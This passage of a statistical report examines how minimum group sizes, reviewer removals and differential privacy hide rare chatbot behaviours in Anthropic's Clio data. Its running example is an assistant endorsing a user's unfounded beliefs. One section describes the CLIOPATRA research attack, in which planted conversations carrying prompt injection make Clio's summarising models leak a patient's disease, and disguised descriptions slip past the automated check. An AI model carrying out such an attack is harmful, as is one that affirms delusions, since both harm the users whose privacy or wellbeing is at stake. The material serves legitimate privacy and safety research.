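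The discoveries also came from safety runs, in which authorized staff could investigate the accounts. In a research run, the keyword cluster would probably still have appeared, because it was large and involved many accounts. But an outside researcher would have seen a popular topic and had no way to learn that the accounts were working together.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the embedding step makes new topics harder to find. An embedding model gives each text a fixed position based on what it learned in training, so it may do poorly on subjects that emerged later. Their system doesn't use embeddings. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation, and a program counts the keywords. The model then proposes topics based on the most common keywords and assigns each conversation to one topic or none. The system repeats the process within each topic and among the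 unassigned conversations.

That last group could be a useful place to look for unexpected behavior, since k-means would have forced the same conversations into the nearest cluster. But the model receives only the most frequent keywords, and one that appeared in 25 of 250,000 conversations would be unlikely to be among them in the first round. It would be more likely to appear in later rounds, when the groups are smaller, unless earlier rounds had already split the 25 conversations among different topics.

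## Minimum group sizes and the lowest rate that can be reported

Fixed categories avoid the problems of clustering, but Clio still withholds any count below the minimum group size. With a minimum of 50 conversations, the illustrative value from Annamalai and colleagues, the analyst would see no count for the running example even if a perfect classifier found all 25 cases.

### From a minimum count to a minimum rate

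Suppose a sample has *n* conversations, the minimum group size is *T*, and a behavior occurs at a true rate *p*. The sample will contain *np* cases on average, and the category appears if the actual count reaches *T*. The lowest rate likely to be reported is therefore close to *T*/*n*, which is 1 in 5,000 when *T* is 50 and *n* is 250,000.

A behavior at exactly that rate would appear in only about half of all samples, because the count varies from draw to draw. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when cases are rare and independent. If the expected number of cases is $\lambda = np$, the probability of finding exactly *k* of them is

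$$P(N = k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

and the probability that the category appears is the sum of these terms from *T* upward. With 50 expected cases, it is 52%. For a 95% chance, the expected number has to be about 62, or 1 in 4,000 conversations. That is the lowest reportable rate for this sample and this minimum, if "likely to show" means 95%. A handy approximation for the expected number is $T + 1.65\sqrt{T}$.

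At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of matching conversations is 25, and the chance of drawing 50 or more is about seven in a million. The company would need a sample of about 620,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the category.

| Minimum | Expected cases needed | Lowest reportable rate, 250,000 conversations | Lowest reportable rate, one of ten equal slices | Sample needed for a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
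|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22 | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 1,140 | 220,000 |
| 50 | 62 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 | 620,000 |
| 200 | 224 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 110 | 2.2 million |

Handa and colleagues used a minimum group size of 15 for work tasks, while Anthropic uses a minimum of 200 for countries in its economic data. The choice matters even for behaviors that are not especially rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, so a sample of 250,000 would contain about 190 cases on average. The number of cases would practically always reach a minimum of 50, but would reach 200 only about one time in four.

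These figures assume a perfect classifier. The minimum applies to the number of conversations the classifier flags, so false positives can lift a category above it and missed cases can keep a category below it. With a classifier that has 80% recall and no false positives, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 3,200 for the category to be reported. In the running example, the flawed classifier's count of 80 would be published, but the count from a classifier that flagged exactly the 25 true cases would be withheld.

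With open clusters, the lowest rate that can be reported in practice can be much higher than the minimum group size implies. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford study from Anthropic's pilot, in which 249,834 conversations formed 185 clusters of user requests, an average of about 1,350 each. One of the lowest rates it reports is for friction caused by a user's adversarial intent, at 0.6% of the conversations with friction. That is about 750 conversations, or 1 in 335 overall, which is 30 times the rate of the behavior in the running example.

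### Dividing the sample

Besides the overall rate, researchers usually want to know whether it changed from week to week or is higher in some languages than others. Clio also applies its minimum group size to the smaller group for each week or language.

If the running example were split into ten equal weekly slices, each would have 25,000 conversations and an average of 2.5 cases. With a minimum of 50, the behavior would have to occur in 1 in 400 conversations, 25 times its actual rate, to be likely to appear in a given week. To show a rate of 1 in 10,000 in a given week, the company would need about 6.2 million conversations across all ten weeks, and about 7 million for a 95% chance that the behavior appears in every week.

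Comparing two models is less demanding. If half the sample came from before a release and half from after, the lowest reportable rate in each half would be about 1 in 2,000.

Grouping by language or country is harder because the groups differ so much in size. Shao and colleagues had data for 153 countries, but compared only the 19 with at least 2,000 conversations. In a country with 2,000, a behavior would have to occur in about 3% of conversations to reliably meet a minimum of 50 conversations. This didn't limit their comparison, which covered common behaviors such as asking for explanations. But someone studying harm to speakers of a less common language would see almost nothing, even if the rate in that language were many times the average.

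### When a few accounts produce the cases

A behavior can also occur in enough conversations but come from too few accounts. Suppose a system requires 50 conversations from at least 20 accounts, and 12 people who return to the same delusion every day have 100 of the conversations in the sample. The behavior occurs in 1 in 2,500 conversations, which is above the lowest reportable rate, but the system does not report it. If these 12 people are the only ones on the platform who have such conversations, a larger sample cannot meet the account minimum.

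Random sampling makes this less likely than it sounds. Suppose a platform has 25 million conversations during the study, the behavior occurs in 2,500 of them, and the company samples 1%. The sample will contain 25 cases on average, but the number of accounts depends on how the cases were spread:

| Users with the behavior | Cases per user | Expected cases in the sample | Expected accounts in the sample |
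|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 250 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| 5 | 500 | 25 | 5 |

An account with *m* cases has a $1 - 0.99^m$ chance of contributing at least one to the sample. Even users with ten cases each will mostly contribute one or none, so the account minimum hardly matters for them. It matters in the last row, but an account would need more than 35 conversations a day to reach 500 in the roughly two weeks the Stanford sample covered. Automated accounts could easily reach that rate, but very few people would.

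The account minimum is therefore more likely to hide a few automated accounts than Marta and the other 24 users. That could change if the minimum were much higher, and Anthropic plans to raise it.

### Blanks, zeros and counts that run high

Public health researchers face the same problem when they study deaths in small counties. CDC WONDER, a public database run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, withholds death counts below 10. *Surveillance for Cancer Incidence and Mortality*, a report on cancer in the United States in 2013, withholds counts below 16 because a small count could reveal who the patients are and a rate based on so few cases is unreliable. By the square-root rule, a count of 16 has a sampling error of 4, or 25%. Both sources would publish a count of 25.

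The simplest mistake is to read a blank as zero. *Exploring the Association Between the "Big Five" Personality Traits and Fatal Opioid Overdose* reports that in 2014, only 585 of 3,007 US counties had enough opioid deaths for WONDER to publish a count. Those counts added up to 23,923, but the true total was 28,647. Someone who read the blanks as zeros would miss all the deaths in the other 2,422 counties, an average of about two per county and about 16% of the national total.

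The count for a rare chatbot behavior can be withheld, just as it can for those small counties. If the behavior falls below the minimum group size in every sample, an analyst who reads blanks as zeros will conclude that it never happens.

Leaving out the blanks causes the opposite error. Near the minimum, a category appears only when chance has pushed its count up, so the published counts are too high on average. For a Poisson count, the average of the published values is

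$$E[N \mid N \ge T] = \lambda\,\frac{P(N \ge T-1)}{P(N \ge T)}$$

The fraction is always greater than 1. With a minimum of 50, it has these effects:

| Expected cases | Chance that the category appears | Average count when it appears | Average if blanks count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 53 | 4 |
| 50 | 52% | 55 | 29 |
| 62 | 95% | 63 | 60 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 100 | 100 |

When 50 cases are expected, an analyst who ignores the blanks gets 55 on average, and one who treats them as zeros gets 29. Both errors are small once the expected count is well above the minimum.

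Changes over time are even easier to misread. Suppose a new model has no effect on the behavior, and 50 cases are expected both before and after its release. The category then has a 50% chance of appearing in only one of the two samples, which would look like a new problem or a successful fix. A real doubling from 12 cases to 24 would not show up in either sample. If the 25 cases in the running example doubled to 50, the category would have roughly even odds of appearing in the second sample.

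*Trends and Disparities in Aspiration Pneumonitis Mortality With Co‐Listed Stroke* leaves suppressed counts out of its trend models to avoid misleading percentage changes. This prevents false zeros, but it doesn't remove the upward bias in the remaining counts. Suppose the expected number of cases falls from 70 to 40. When the category still appeared, its published counts would average about 70 at the start and 53 at the end, so a 43% decline would look like one of about 25%.

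### Estimating from a blank

A blank represents a range of possible counts, from 0 to 49 if the minimum is 50. Some systems publish zeros and withhold only small positive counts. The WONDER data in *Trends and disparities in depression-related mortality among older adults* withheld cells of one to nine deaths, so a blank meant at least one death.

The range describes the sample, and the underlying rate could be slightly higher because the sample might have contained unusually few cases. With 62 expected cases, there is about a 5% chance of drawing fewer than 50. At the 95% confidence level, a blank therefore rules out underlying rates above about 1 in 4,000, which is also the lowest reportable rate.

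This calculation works only if the analyst knows the minimum and knows that the system looked for the behavior. A fixed category meets the second condition because the study design specifies the behavior to look for. If the system uses open clusters, a missing cluster might mean that the behavior was too rare, that k-means spread it across other clusters, or that Anthropic merged it with something else. Because Anthropic does not publish its minimums for Clio, outside readers cannot work out the upper limit even for a fixed category.

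Statisticians call a count known only to lie below some limit "left-censored". They can combine it with published counts by calculating the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results under each possible value of the expected count. For several samples of the same size with a constant underlying rate, it is

$$L(\lambda) = \prod_{\text{published}} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{N_i}}{N_i!}\ \times \prod_{\text{blank}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

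The likelihood of a given $\lambda$ is a product with one factor for each sample. The factor for a published count is the probability of that exact number, and the factor for a blank is the probability of any number below the minimum. The best estimate is the $\lambda$ that makes the product largest. Suppose four samples produce counts of 52 and 55 and two blanks. The published counts average 53.5, and counting the blanks as zeros lowers the average to about 27. The likelihood is highest when $\lambda$ is about 49.

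The method needs some published counts to produce a useful estimate. In the running example, the likelihood of the single blank is 100% if the expected count is 0 and 99.999% if it is 25, so the blank fits a behavior that never happens about as well as one that happens at the rate the company wants to detect. Collecting more blanks helps little. Ten separate samples of 250,000, all blank, would lower the upper limit only from 62 expected cases per sample to about 45, even though together they would contain about 250 true cases.

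Publishing a single count for all ten samples would work far better, since 250 cases would meet every minimum in the first table.

*Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER* (Quick, 2019) tested how much information can be recovered when small counts are suppressed. It used heart disease deaths from 1980, which the CDC had published in full because its suppression rule did not yet exist. The data covered 3,109 counties and six age groups, and nearly half of the more than 18,000 counts were below 10. Quick treated those counts as unknown, estimated them in three ways, and compared the estimates with the published figures.

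One method replaced each hidden count with the number of deaths expected in a county of that size at the state's average death rate. Another started from the state average but treated the hidden count as censored, as the likelihood above does. The most elaborate method also used data from neighboring counties and other age groups.

The estimates of each county's overall age-adjusted death rate had correlations of 0.73, 0.74 and 0.65 with the real rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. The methods did much worse on the hidden counts themselves, with no correlation above 0.27 in the four age groups from 55 upward. Quick still recommends the most elaborate method because it gave more precise estimates and described the data with far fewer effective parameters. But the test suggests that even good methods recover broad patterns much better than individual missing numbers.

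Suppressing small groups is a problem for studies of rare chatbot behaviors, because the missing rate is often the one the study was meant to measure. Filling the gap with an average assumes away the difference the study is looking for. If an analyst gave a suppressed language the average rate of all the others, the results could never show that the assistant was more dangerous in that language.

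A simpler approach is to try several values for the suppressed counts and see whether the conclusion changes. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* recalculates its trends with every suppressed count set to 1, then 5, then 9, and then with those counts left out. This is a reasonable check when a suppressed count can be at most nine deaths. With a minimum group size of 50, a suppressed count can be anywhere from 0 to 49, and the midpoint can be badly wrong. In the running example, filling in 25 for each of the ten weekly blanks would give a total of 250 cases, ten times the true number.

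### Recovering a hidden count by subtraction

A reader can sometimes work out a suppressed count exactly. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% of which showed low frustration and 29% medium. If "high" was the only other option, the one remaining conversation must have been high.

The same arithmetic could reveal the 25 cases. Suppose a fixed-label classifier sorted all 250,000 conversations by whether the assistant endorsed an unfounded belief:

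| Answer | Count | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 249,700 | Yes |
| Partly | 275 | Yes |
| Clearly | 25 | No |
| Total | 250,000 | Yes |

Subtracting the two published answers from the total leaves 25, so for this question the minimum group size would not hide the count from a careful analyst. Rounding would hide it, because if the system reported percentages to one decimal place, each figure could be off by up to 125 conversations, five times the number of cases.

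Statistical offices often prevent subtraction through complementary suppression, which means withholding a second cell even if it is large enough to publish. If the system above also withheld "partly", a reader would know only that the two hidden counts added up to 300. Since at least one of them must be below 50, "clearly" could be anything from 0 to 49 or from 251 to 300. This protects the small count, but the analyst also loses the "partly" count of 275, which is well above the minimum.

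Anthropic takes a more permissive view and considers recovery by subtraction a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, a small group or an organization. That seems reasonable for the running example, because learning that 25 unknown people out of a very large user base received a certain kind of reply does not help anyone identify Marta. It would be different if the 25 were the only users in a small town, or if the reader could combine the count with several other facets.

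Subtraction can also recover the total for a group of withheld counts. WONDER withheld the number of overdose deaths for about 69% of US counties in 2017, and *Accurate spatiotemporal mapping of drug overdose deaths by machine learning of drug-related web-searches* divided the known total of withheld deaths among those counties in proportion to their populations. A chatbot study could do the same with suppressed weeks if it had the overall count. The total for those weeks would be exact, but the weekly figures would be guesses that assumed a constant rate.

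A researcher measuring a rare behavior can plan for this by asking one question with a few answers that cover every conversation and requesting exact counts. The company may not release them, especially if other results from the same run would make the group easier to identify.

### Clusters that reviewers remove

The minimum group size depends only on how many conversations and accounts a category contains. The human review in the 2026 pilot depended on what the clusters described. According to Anthropic, the open-ended clusters it altered or removed were distributed as follows:

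| Study | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average. Stanford's were more than twice the average size, so a larger sample would not have restored them.

A loss of about 4% would be easy to correct if it were random. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a sample contain some behavior, and the review removes 4% of all conversations at random. About 960 of the 1,000 will remain, and dividing by 0.96 recovers the original count. But the review withheld descriptions of ways around Claude's safeguards. If the behavior is a role-play trick of that kind, the review might remove 900 of the 1,000 conversations, and dividing the remaining 100 by 0.96 would give an estimate of about 104 instead of 1,000.

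This could also distort comparisons between models. If a new model were three times as easy to trick as the old one, the clusters that showed the difference would be the most likely to be missing, so the released data could make the two models look equally safe.

Removing clusters that could help people evade safeguards would affect only some conversations like the running example. Marta asked about streetlights in the ordinary way, and a description of her conversation would not help anyone evade a safeguard. But if another user had told Claude to play an oracle that never admits doubt, and then taken its answers as real, a cluster describing that instruction might well be removed, even though both users received the same kind of harmful reply.

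There is a good case for withholding such clusters, since publishing a list of working tricks would help people use them. Anthropic also told the researchers which clusters it had altered or removed and why, so they knew where the gaps were. Researchers get no such notice about clusters that are dropped for falling below the minimum size.

The accounts of the Stanford data differ on which results exclude policy violations. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, and that all their statistics come from the rest. Anthropic describes a review of open-ended clusters only, and says it shared the vast majority of results about misuse. Policy violations are missing from every figure in the study if Shao and colleagues are right, but the fixed-label counts still include them if Anthropic is right.

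The published numbers fit Anthropic's account somewhat better. Several fixed-label questions cover all 249,834 conversations, almost exactly the 250,000 that Anthropic says it sampled. If it had first removed 4.28% of the conversations, the original sample would have been about 261,000. If Anthropic's account is right, a researcher could still use a fixed category to estimate how often users get around a safeguard, even without the clusters that describe how they do it.

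## How well thresholds and automated redaction protect users

Withholding small categories hides most behaviors as rare as the one in the running example. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how well minimum category sizes and automated checks protect people like Marta.

Publishing grouped results is at least safer than publishing transcripts without names. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 anonymized interviews about AI, conducted by its Interviewer tool. Northeastern University (2026) reported that Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, used an off-the-shelf language model to identify some of the participants. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that the interview script had assured participants that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

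Clio releases no transcripts, so an outsider would have to extract personal details from cluster titles, descriptions and counts.

### Planted markers

A simple way to test for leaks is to plant recognizable strings in some conversations and look for them in the published summaries. Mehta (2026) did this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 invented conversations, about 60% of which contained a marker such as a fake email address or phone number. K-means grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, and a program summarized each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained markers, 50 had summaries that included at least one.

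Mehta then set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and had a program delete anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a US ZIP code or a planted marker. This left 32 clusters, and none of their summaries contained a marker.

Mehta did not test the two defenses separately, but the deletion probably provided nearly all of the protection. All 32 remaining clusters contained markers, and in the first run only two clusters with markers had not leaked. If both runs produced the same clusters, at least 30 of the 32 would still have leaked with the minimum size alone. The program was also set up to recognize the markers, an advantage it would not have with a phrase like "a tenant in Norwich who decodes her streetlights".

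Clio's descriptions are not supposed to quote conversations, so the 96% leak rate does not apply to them. A model is more likely to leak a private fact by paraphrasing it, which Mehta's search for exact copies could not detect.

### Planted conversations

CLIOPATRA tests for that failure. The study came out in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has accepted it for this year's meeting. Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, using 100 patients from a synthetic medical database covering 47 diseases. They had Claude write a conversation for each patient that included the patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. For each patient, they mixed the conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, ran their copy of Clio on the mix, and tried to learn the disease from the cluster descriptions.

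They assumed that the attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or a social media post. The attacker also had a list of possible diseases, knew which models the system used and the minimum cluster size, and could read the published descriptions and submit conversations from a few accounts.

The planted conversations resemble the patient's, so k-means tends to put them in the same cluster. They also contain text that the system's models treat as instructions, a technique called prompt injection, which makes private details more likely to remain in the description. Nearly all the other conversations in the cluster are the attacker's, so the minimum group size does not hide the patient among many other people.

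In one version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only when a description clearly matched the patient. In another, a language model read the descriptions and always gave an answer.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the selective attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct | Patients correctly diagnosed when the attacker always answered |
|---|---|---|---|
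| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 81% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

Without any cluster descriptions, a language model guessed the disease correctly for 22% of patients.

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Alibaba's Qwen model family. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so 17% is more relevant. Even 17% is a serious failure, because the attacker was right about all 17 patients.

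Even without any help from the attacker, Claude's short answers in Clio's first layer included the disease for 49% of the patients and the gender for 53%. Whether this breaks Clio's rules is debatable, because the instruction to leave out personal details gives examples such as names and locations, not illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's broader privacy claims cover illnesses too. They also tried the attack on 100 invented programming requests that contained an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service, and recovered the key from 56 of them with Claude models. The requests told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made it easier to extract.

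### Larger samples and the automated check

The attack became much weaker as the number of other conversations grew, because the planted conversations ended up with the patient's less often. These results are for Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms:

| Conversations from WildChat | Patients whose disease the attacker extracted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

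The last figure is two patients out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The attack's answers for both patients were correct. Someone who knew five symptoms but hadn't seen the descriptions would have guessed right about half the time, so for these two patients the attack mainly made an already good guess certain.

Anthropic's pilot used even larger samples, and some of its clusters were larger too. Annamalai and colleagues kept the average at 50 conversations per cluster, while Stanford's clusters of user requests averaged about 1,350. If the model that writes the description still reads only 50 answers, a patient in a cluster of 1,350 has about a 4% chance of being included.

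The automated privacy check provided no protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease from 163 clusters across the four model families. None scored low enough for the check to remove it, and more than half got a 5, the best possible score. Using a stronger Claude model as the checker made no difference.

Tamkin and colleagues reported 98% accuracy for the same kind of check, but their test relied on inserted details such as names and addresses. A description of a man of 52 with night sweats and tuberculosis has no such details and fits many people, so a high score is reasonable. The description exposes someone only to a reader who already knows his age and one of his symptoms and has arranged for his conversation to be in that cluster. The check is applied to each description by itself, so its score can't reflect what the reader already knows.

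A human reviewer might notice something odd in the descriptions, so Annamalai and colleagues also tried disguising them. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, while the share of patients exposed fell only from 26% to 25%. The disguised descriptions might well get past a human reviewer, but the researchers did not test this.

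Planting conversations seems essential to the attack. Liu and colleagues had earlier tested whether an attacker could tell from a Clio-like system's output if a particular conversation was in the data. Their attacker knew every other conversation but planted none, and Annamalai and colleagues describe this earlier attack as mostly ineffective against Clio.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the aggregate data from all three pilot studies in August 2026, Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which mainly studies privacy from an attacker's point of view. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or find another violation of Anthropic's privacy threat model, which defines the harms a release must prevent and the kind of attacker it must withstand. Anthropic gave the team $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more.

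The threat model covers four harms:

| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Linking a person to their use of Claude | Showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Learning a sensitive fact about a person | Inferring that someone has a serious medical condition |
| Learning something about a small group | Exposing members of a recognizable local congregation |
| Learning an organization's secrets | Finding a company's unannounced product plans |

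The attacker Anthropic describes is based on the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic assumes this person also has the most capable AI models and knows how Clio works, including prompts much like those the company published in 2024.

An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Anthropic considers it much worse for an attacker to narrow a cluster to 20 real people who want advice on ending a relationship than to 20 who like swimming.

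The Imperial team identified no users and found no violation of the threat model, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence. When many people use the same tool, their conversations can contain the same distinctive text, some of which can end up in the cluster description. Anthropic does not count this as a violation because the team could not connect the project to an identifiable person, small group or organization. Still, the finding shows that distinctive wording from real conversations can remain after Claude summarizes them and staff review every description.

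Anthropic plans to "substantially" raise the minimum number of users per cluster, so that only extremely widely used tools, if any, could show up this way. It also plans to change how Clio writes descriptions and to run the Imperial team's linking method on future releases.

One advantage of the audit over CLIOPATRA is that it examined real published data, after every layer of protection and the human review. But two weeks of work by one team cannot rule out every method of identifying someone. The team also worked with existing clusters, so its result provides little evidence about an attacker who plants conversations before the sample is drawn. Anthropic has updated the threat model since the audit, so the published version differs from the one the team received.

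### Could someone plant conversations in the real system?

In *Research highlight*, a March 2026 blog post about CLIOPATRA, Ted points out that privacy researchers have known for decades that people who can add their own records can defeat k-anonymity. Tamkin and colleagues did not list this among Clio's remaining privacy risks in 2024. The 2026 threat model covers it, and describes planting conversations as possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

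Anthropic gives several reasons why an attack using planted conversations would be difficult. It discloses the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. A random sample from a very large amount of traffic would have to include the planted conversations, and they would have to cluster tightly enough to meet the minimum sizes. The resulting description would then have to pass the automated and human reviews.

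Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening Clio to outside researchers and publishing the clusters gives outsiders a motive and the means to attack it. A researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn about a study's design in advance. They argue that neither the threat model nor the audit adequately covers this possibility. In their view, Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions. They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this.

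Anthropic has seen traffic on that scale. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts it called fraudulent, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an earlier case in which three other AI companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These operations show that someone can obtain enough accounts and send enough messages, but not that anyone has planted conversations to expose a Clio user. The companies wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, which is probably worth far more to them than one person's medical history is to most attackers.

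The attacker's main obstacle may be the chance that the patient's conversation is never sampled, rather than the number of conversations they must plant. Suppose Anthropic samples 1% of 25 million conversations. An attacker would need to submit 5,000 conversations to get an average of 50 into the sample, which is tiny compared with the operations above. But the patient's conversation has only a 1% chance of being sampled, and the attacker can't improve those odds.

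Annamalai and colleagues always included the patient's conversation in the data, so their success rates apply only to people whose conversations have been sampled. If 1% of conversations are sampled and the attack then works 2% of the time, a patient with one conversation has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being exposed. Someone with 100 conversations about the same illness would be at much greater risk, because the chance that at least one is in the sample rises to 63%.

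Random sampling is therefore a stronger defense than Anthropic's argument suggests, and keeping the sampling period secret may be a weaker one. The pilot partnerships began in February 2026 and the sampled conversations took place in April and May, so people involved in the studies may have known the likely questions beforehand, though there is no sign that anyone exploited this. Anthropic argues that a malicious researcher could do little because its staff review every study design and test it on WildChat first. These checks would help against a suspicious question, but not against an ordinary question combined with planted conversations.

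Anthropic also describes the attacker as trying to push someone into a small, revealing cluster. It does not discuss planted text that gives instructions to the models, which is central to CLIOPATRA.

### The cost to small categories

Raising the minimum number of users should make the attack harder. The procedure Annamalai and colleagues published for their copy of the system enforces a minimum number of conversations but not of accounts, so an attacker on the real system would also need enough accounts. Larger clusters would also make the model that writes the description less likely to read the patient's answer.

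Annamalai and colleagues consider thresholds and automated redaction insufficient without a formal privacy guarantee. When they attacked a version of Urania, which adds noise for differential privacy, the share of correct answers with Claude models fell from 100% to 48%, even at a weak privacy setting.

All the leaks in these tests came through written descriptions. A fixed-label classifier produces only counts, which leaves much less room for private details to leak, so a minimum number of users chosen to make descriptions safe may be higher than counts need. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use works this way and publishes only results aggregated over 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker would be unlikely to extract open-ended information from it. They warn that planted accounts could still help a small group reach the minimum, but they did not test this.

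Higher minimums and added noise both affect small categories most. In Mehta's test, a minimum of 25 removed 41% of the clusters but only about 7% of the markers, because the clusters it removed were small. A minimum high enough to hide a popular software project would also hide the 25 conversations in the running example. With added noise, a system could publish a count for them, but the error could be larger than the count.

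## Differential privacy: noise on counts and on the choice of categories

With differential privacy, a company could publish a count for the 25 conversations without a minimum group size, as long as it chose the category in advance. Whether the count is accurate enough to use depends on how strongly the company protects each person and how many other results it publishes from the same data.

### What ε and δ limit

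Imagine two versions of the sample that are identical except that only one includes Marta's conversation. Differential privacy requires any published result to be almost as likely with one version as with the other. In symbols, a procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here *D* and *D′* are any two datasets that differ by one protected unit, such as one conversation or everything from one user. *M*(*D*) is what the procedure publishes from *D*, including the random noise, and *S* is any set of possible results. The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped.

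The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2.72, so no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with Marta's conversation as without it, apart from the allowance δ. If an outsider is initially 50% sure that her conversation is in the sample, the published results could make the outsider at most 52% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5. These limits apply even if the outsider has read every other conversation.

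The parameter δ is a probability that the ratio limit does not have to cover. It needs to be tiny, because a procedure that published each conversation in full with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁶.

### Noise on one count

For counts, the standard method is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number *x* drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

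$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b},\qquad b=\frac{C}{\varepsilon}$$

where *C* is the maximum contribution, the most that one protected unit can change the count. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,C/\varepsilon$.

Suppose the company publishes a count of 27 at ε = 1. The noise was 2 if the true count is 25 with Marta's conversation included, or 3 if the true count is 24 without it. With *b* = 1, noise of 2 is *e* (about 2.72) times as likely as noise of 3, the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

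If each account in the running example has one conversation, *C* is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The sampling error is 5, and adding the noise raises the total error only to 5.2. The noise is the same size whether the count is 25 or 25,000.

It can grow quickly, though. This table shows what happens to the count of 25 under different settings:

| ε | Maximum conversations per user | Overlapping facets | Standard deviation of noise | Range of 95% of published counts |
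|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 22 to 28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 14 | −5 to 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 14 | −5 to 55 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 28 | −35 to 85 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 283 | −574 to 624 |

The noise in the third row protects users who have up to 10 conversations in the sample. All 10 might contain the behavior, so the noise has to hide a change of 10 in the count.

At ε = 1 with one conversation per user, the company could still detect a doubling from 25 to 50 between two models. The difference of 25 would be about 2.8 times its standard error, assuming no user is in both samples. At ε = 0.1, the difference would be only 1.1 times its standard error, and an analyst could easily mistake a real doubling for chance.

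### Why overlapping facets share the budget

Suppose one facet assigns each conversation to exactly one of 20 topics. Removing Marta's conversation lowers one count by 1 and leaves the other 19 unchanged, so the company can use the full ε = 1 for every topic.

Suppose the company instead asks 20 yes-or-no questions about every conversation. Marta's conversation could add 1 to all 20 counts, and an outsider could combine those counts to learn more about it. If each count has an ε of 1, the combined limit is 20. To keep the total at 1, the company has to give each count an ε of 0.05, which raises the standard deviation of the noise on each count from 1.4 to 28.

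When the protected unit is a user, topics are no longer disjoint, because one user's conversations can fall into several topics. If each user has at most 10 conversations, removing one user changes the topic counts by at most 10 in total. Adding noise with *C* = 10 to every topic count is therefore enough, and the company still does not have to divide ε by the number of topics.

The company could also divide the budget unequally. It could give half of ε = 1 to the question about delusions and split the rest among the other 19. The noise on the 25 cases would then have a standard deviation of 2.8. For the other questions it would be about 54, which hardly matters for categories with thousands of conversations. But the company would have to decide which rare behavior it cared about before it saw the results.

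Adding up the ε values also overstates the privacy loss when there are many results. Tighter accounting methods exist, including Rényi differential privacy, which *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) uses to choose which categories to publish. With Gaussian noise, the error grows with the square root of the number of facets. For 20 facets at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, its standard deviation would fall from 28 to about 19, which is still almost four times the sampling error.

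### Capping heavy users

The system enforces the maximum contribution by discarding any conversations a user has beyond it. Suppose 10 of the 25 cases come from 10 heavy users, each with 40 conversations in the data, and the system keeps 10 random conversations per user. Each of those 10 cases has a one in four chance of being kept, so on average 2.5 remain and the expected count falls from 25 to 17.5. Averaging several samples reduces the noise but not this bias. Raising the maximum to 40 would remove the bias but increase the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to 57.

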